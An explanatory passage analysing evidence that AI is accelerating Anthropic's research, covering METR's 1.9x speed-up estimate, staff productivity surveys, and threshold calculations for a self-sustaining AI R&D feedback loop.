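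Attributing that acceleration to AI is harder. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from the roughly 100-page assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

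There is little sign that METR set out to find an acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated either. Its public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early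 warning threshold.

### A step or a continuing rise?

The figure of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods, so it can't distinguish a one-off boost from a feedback loop. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, the company would make 1.9 years of progress, measured at the old pace, in the following year. If the pace instead climbed steadily from its old level to 2.8 times that level over the year, the company would make the same progress but start the next year moving about 1.5 times as fast as in the first case.

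Estimates of the speed-up have risen as newer models entered the data. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR's November figure was 1.9. A continuing rise would produce this pattern, whereas estimates of a one-off jump should level off. But all three values fit inside METR's confidence interval, and the first was only a lower bound. Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty when it compared growth curves using public benchmarks.

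The company's other inputs did not stay fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If Anthropic made a similar change, some of the acceleration credited to AI came from giving AI many more chips. That source of growth cannot last, because a company that already uses most of its research chips to run agents can continue only by buying more.

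METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. However, its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current one.

### Can AI speed up Anthropic but not Stockfish?

The two METR studies conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic can run its best models at great expense on problems it cares about, while few volunteers would spend as much on a chess engine. Anthropic also has models that the public doesn't. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Most of the public records stop in August, so they could hardly reflect those models' help.

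The studies also measure different kinds of progress. The nanoGPT contest rewards reaching a fixed loss sooner on fixed hardware. A company can raise its capability index in many other ways, such as writing better training problems or building more practice environments for reinforcement learning. AI could greatly speed up that work without producing any new algorithm that would help a contestant.

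If Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from hidden algorithmic discoveries, it would be direct evidence about the efficiency loop in Jones's equation. If it came mainly from data, the historical values of r for algorithms would be a poor guide for forecasting how long it will last. METR saw figures on data efficiency and algorithmic efficiency that might help settle which it was, but they are not public.

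A twofold change is also small compared with the irregularity of most public data series. If a contest produces one new record every two years, doubling the pace would mean one a year, and the change would take several years to notice. Vulnerability reports, however, arrive by the hundred, so even a moderate change in their rate soon stands out.

### How much more productive are researchers?

Estimating the strength of the loop requires measuring how much AI adds to research effort, and the available estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made research engineering 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic by the time Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview that spring.

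Workers' own estimates are higher. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI tools increased the value of their work around March 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues report the result as 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about fourfold from Mythos Preview. By October, staff who used the company's best internal model reported an average gain of twelvefold in informal polls, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

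METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering them. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also cited research showing that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Records of work seem more objective. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's total output. If coding has a constant weight of one-half in a researcher's work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. With a weight of one-third, output exactly doubles. The assumption about the value of a line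 is doubtful because AI may write longer code for the same purpose. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Even a correct figure for individuals would overstate the effect on the whole company, because research also needs experiments. Using Forethought's values, with labour as half of research effort and λ = 0.6, twelve times as much labour raises the pace of software progress by

12^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.1

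A twelvefold gain for each person is compatible with a roughly twofold acceleration for the company. If the twelvefold gain came entirely from faster work and added no duplication, the company's acceleration would be 12^0.5, or about 3.5.

### Fifteen per cent for each index point

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to a single unknown, the percentage by which one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research effort. They use earlier estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so r is 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

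A tripling of efficiency then adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points, a year. To produce those points, companies have had to increase research effort by ln 3, or 1.10, in logarithmic terms:

effort needed per index point = 1.10 / 7.1 = 0.154

Each point has therefore required about 15 per cent more research effort than the last. So far, companies have supplied the increase by hiring people and buying chips. AI could supply it alone only if each additional point of capability raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

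To see whether AI has been this useful, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. The newer model scores 16 points more. If its users became four times as productive, as staff reported for Mythos Preview, the average gain was

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

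or about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very probably too high, so they conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. With METR's survey range of 1.4 to 2, the gain would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

But an average doesn't show whether the return is rising. Suppose the first 8 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the next 8 brought the total to 4 times. The first 8 points then added 5 per cent each, and the next 8 added 12 per cent each. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep increasing, and don't rule out that it will soon reach the threshold. Self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's later internal model. If the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, the return would exceed 15 per cent a point, although that calculation relies on the weakest of all the evidence.

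METR's measured acceleration allows a rough check that does not depend on surveys. Suppose again that software used to supply half of Anthropic's gains. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, it made software progress 2.4 times as fast. With λ = 0.6, that would have taken 4.4 times as much research effort, or 9 per cent more for each of the 16 points. If software had supplied all the earlier gains, AI would have made it progress 1.7 times as fast, which would have taken 2.5 times as much effort, or just under 6 per cent more per point. These figures measure total effort, whereas the surveys measure only people's productivity. The figures are crude because λ is a guess and the newest internal models are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the increase per point.

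Another method, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI by the number of additional AI researchers that one index point is worth. Older studies of the trade-off between training a model longer and running it more suggest that a point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running AI takes 10 per cent of the budget, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. No company publishes this share, but it would have to be between half and all of the budget to meet the 15 per cent threshold.

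### How the threshold depends on the rate of progress

The threefold rate of software progress is one of several published estimates, which range from 1.5-fold to 16-fold a year. The following sensitivity calculation changes only that rate. It keeps research effort tripling each year and the slope of the index at 6.5:

| Efficiency gain per year | Index points per year from better algorithms | Gain in effort per point needed |
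|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6.0 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 7.1 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 11.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 15.0 | 7% |

At sixfold, the threshold is only slightly above the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues derive from the fourfold survey answer. At tenfold, that answer would mean the loop was already self-sustaining.

However, these lower thresholds apply only if better algorithms add more points each year. Some estimates of software progress are higher because they assume that compute adds fewer points. If the slope is 4 instead of 6.5, the same 7.1 points a year imply a sixfold gain in efficiency, but companies still had to triple their effort to get them, so the threshold stays at 15 per cent. Combining the sixfold rate from one study with the slope of 6.5 from another may therefore make the loop look stronger than either study implies.

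Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues left out the recent surge in coding-agent use because they had no spending figures for it. If running agents took 10 per cent of the research budget and grew 100-fold in a year, total effort would have grown by 0.9 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 4.61, or 1.45 in logarithmic terms. With algorithms still adding 7.1 points a year, the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. But efficiency may have grown faster too, and the threefold rate comes from models released before the surge. A fair calculation would need new figures for both.

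The calibration also assumes that better algorithms are as useful when the stock of chips is fixed as they were while training runs were growing. If they are less useful, as the evidence on scale-dependent progress suggests, each doubling of efficiency adds fewer points and the threshold is higher.

### Why do Naam and the AI Futures Project disagree?

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead shifted toward expecting faster progress in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The group now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

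In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, changing a few uncertain inputs can support either view. The table shows how many times larger the gain per index point would have to be, over the same 16 points, for the loop to sustain itself. A value below 1 means the loop already sustains itself.

| Productivity gain for staff | Weight of labour in research | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold | Efficiency rises tenfold |
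|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 4-fold | 1/3 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 2-fold | 1/3 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 5.1 |

The first row comes from counting staff productivity as total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is too generous, since people's work is only part of research. If we give labour a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill did, and accept a two- to fourfold productivity gain, the gap is close to Naam's range when efficiency triples each year, and half as large when it rises tenfold.

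The choice of evidence matters as much as these values. Naam distrusts benchmark scores as a measure of real work, and METR's figure of 1.9 is a change in a benchmark index. The AI Futures Project gives weight to the observed pace of a whole company, which reflects every bottleneck the company has met so far. That is an advantage over surveys of individuals, but the observed pace doesn't show how much of any acceleration would remain if the company stopped adding chips.

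Naam's conclusion is about the strength of the loop on its own, while a forecast for when AI can replace researchers can rely on continued growth in chips, staff and spending. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore replace its researchers with AI in 2027 even if the loop was still several times too weak to sustain itself before then.
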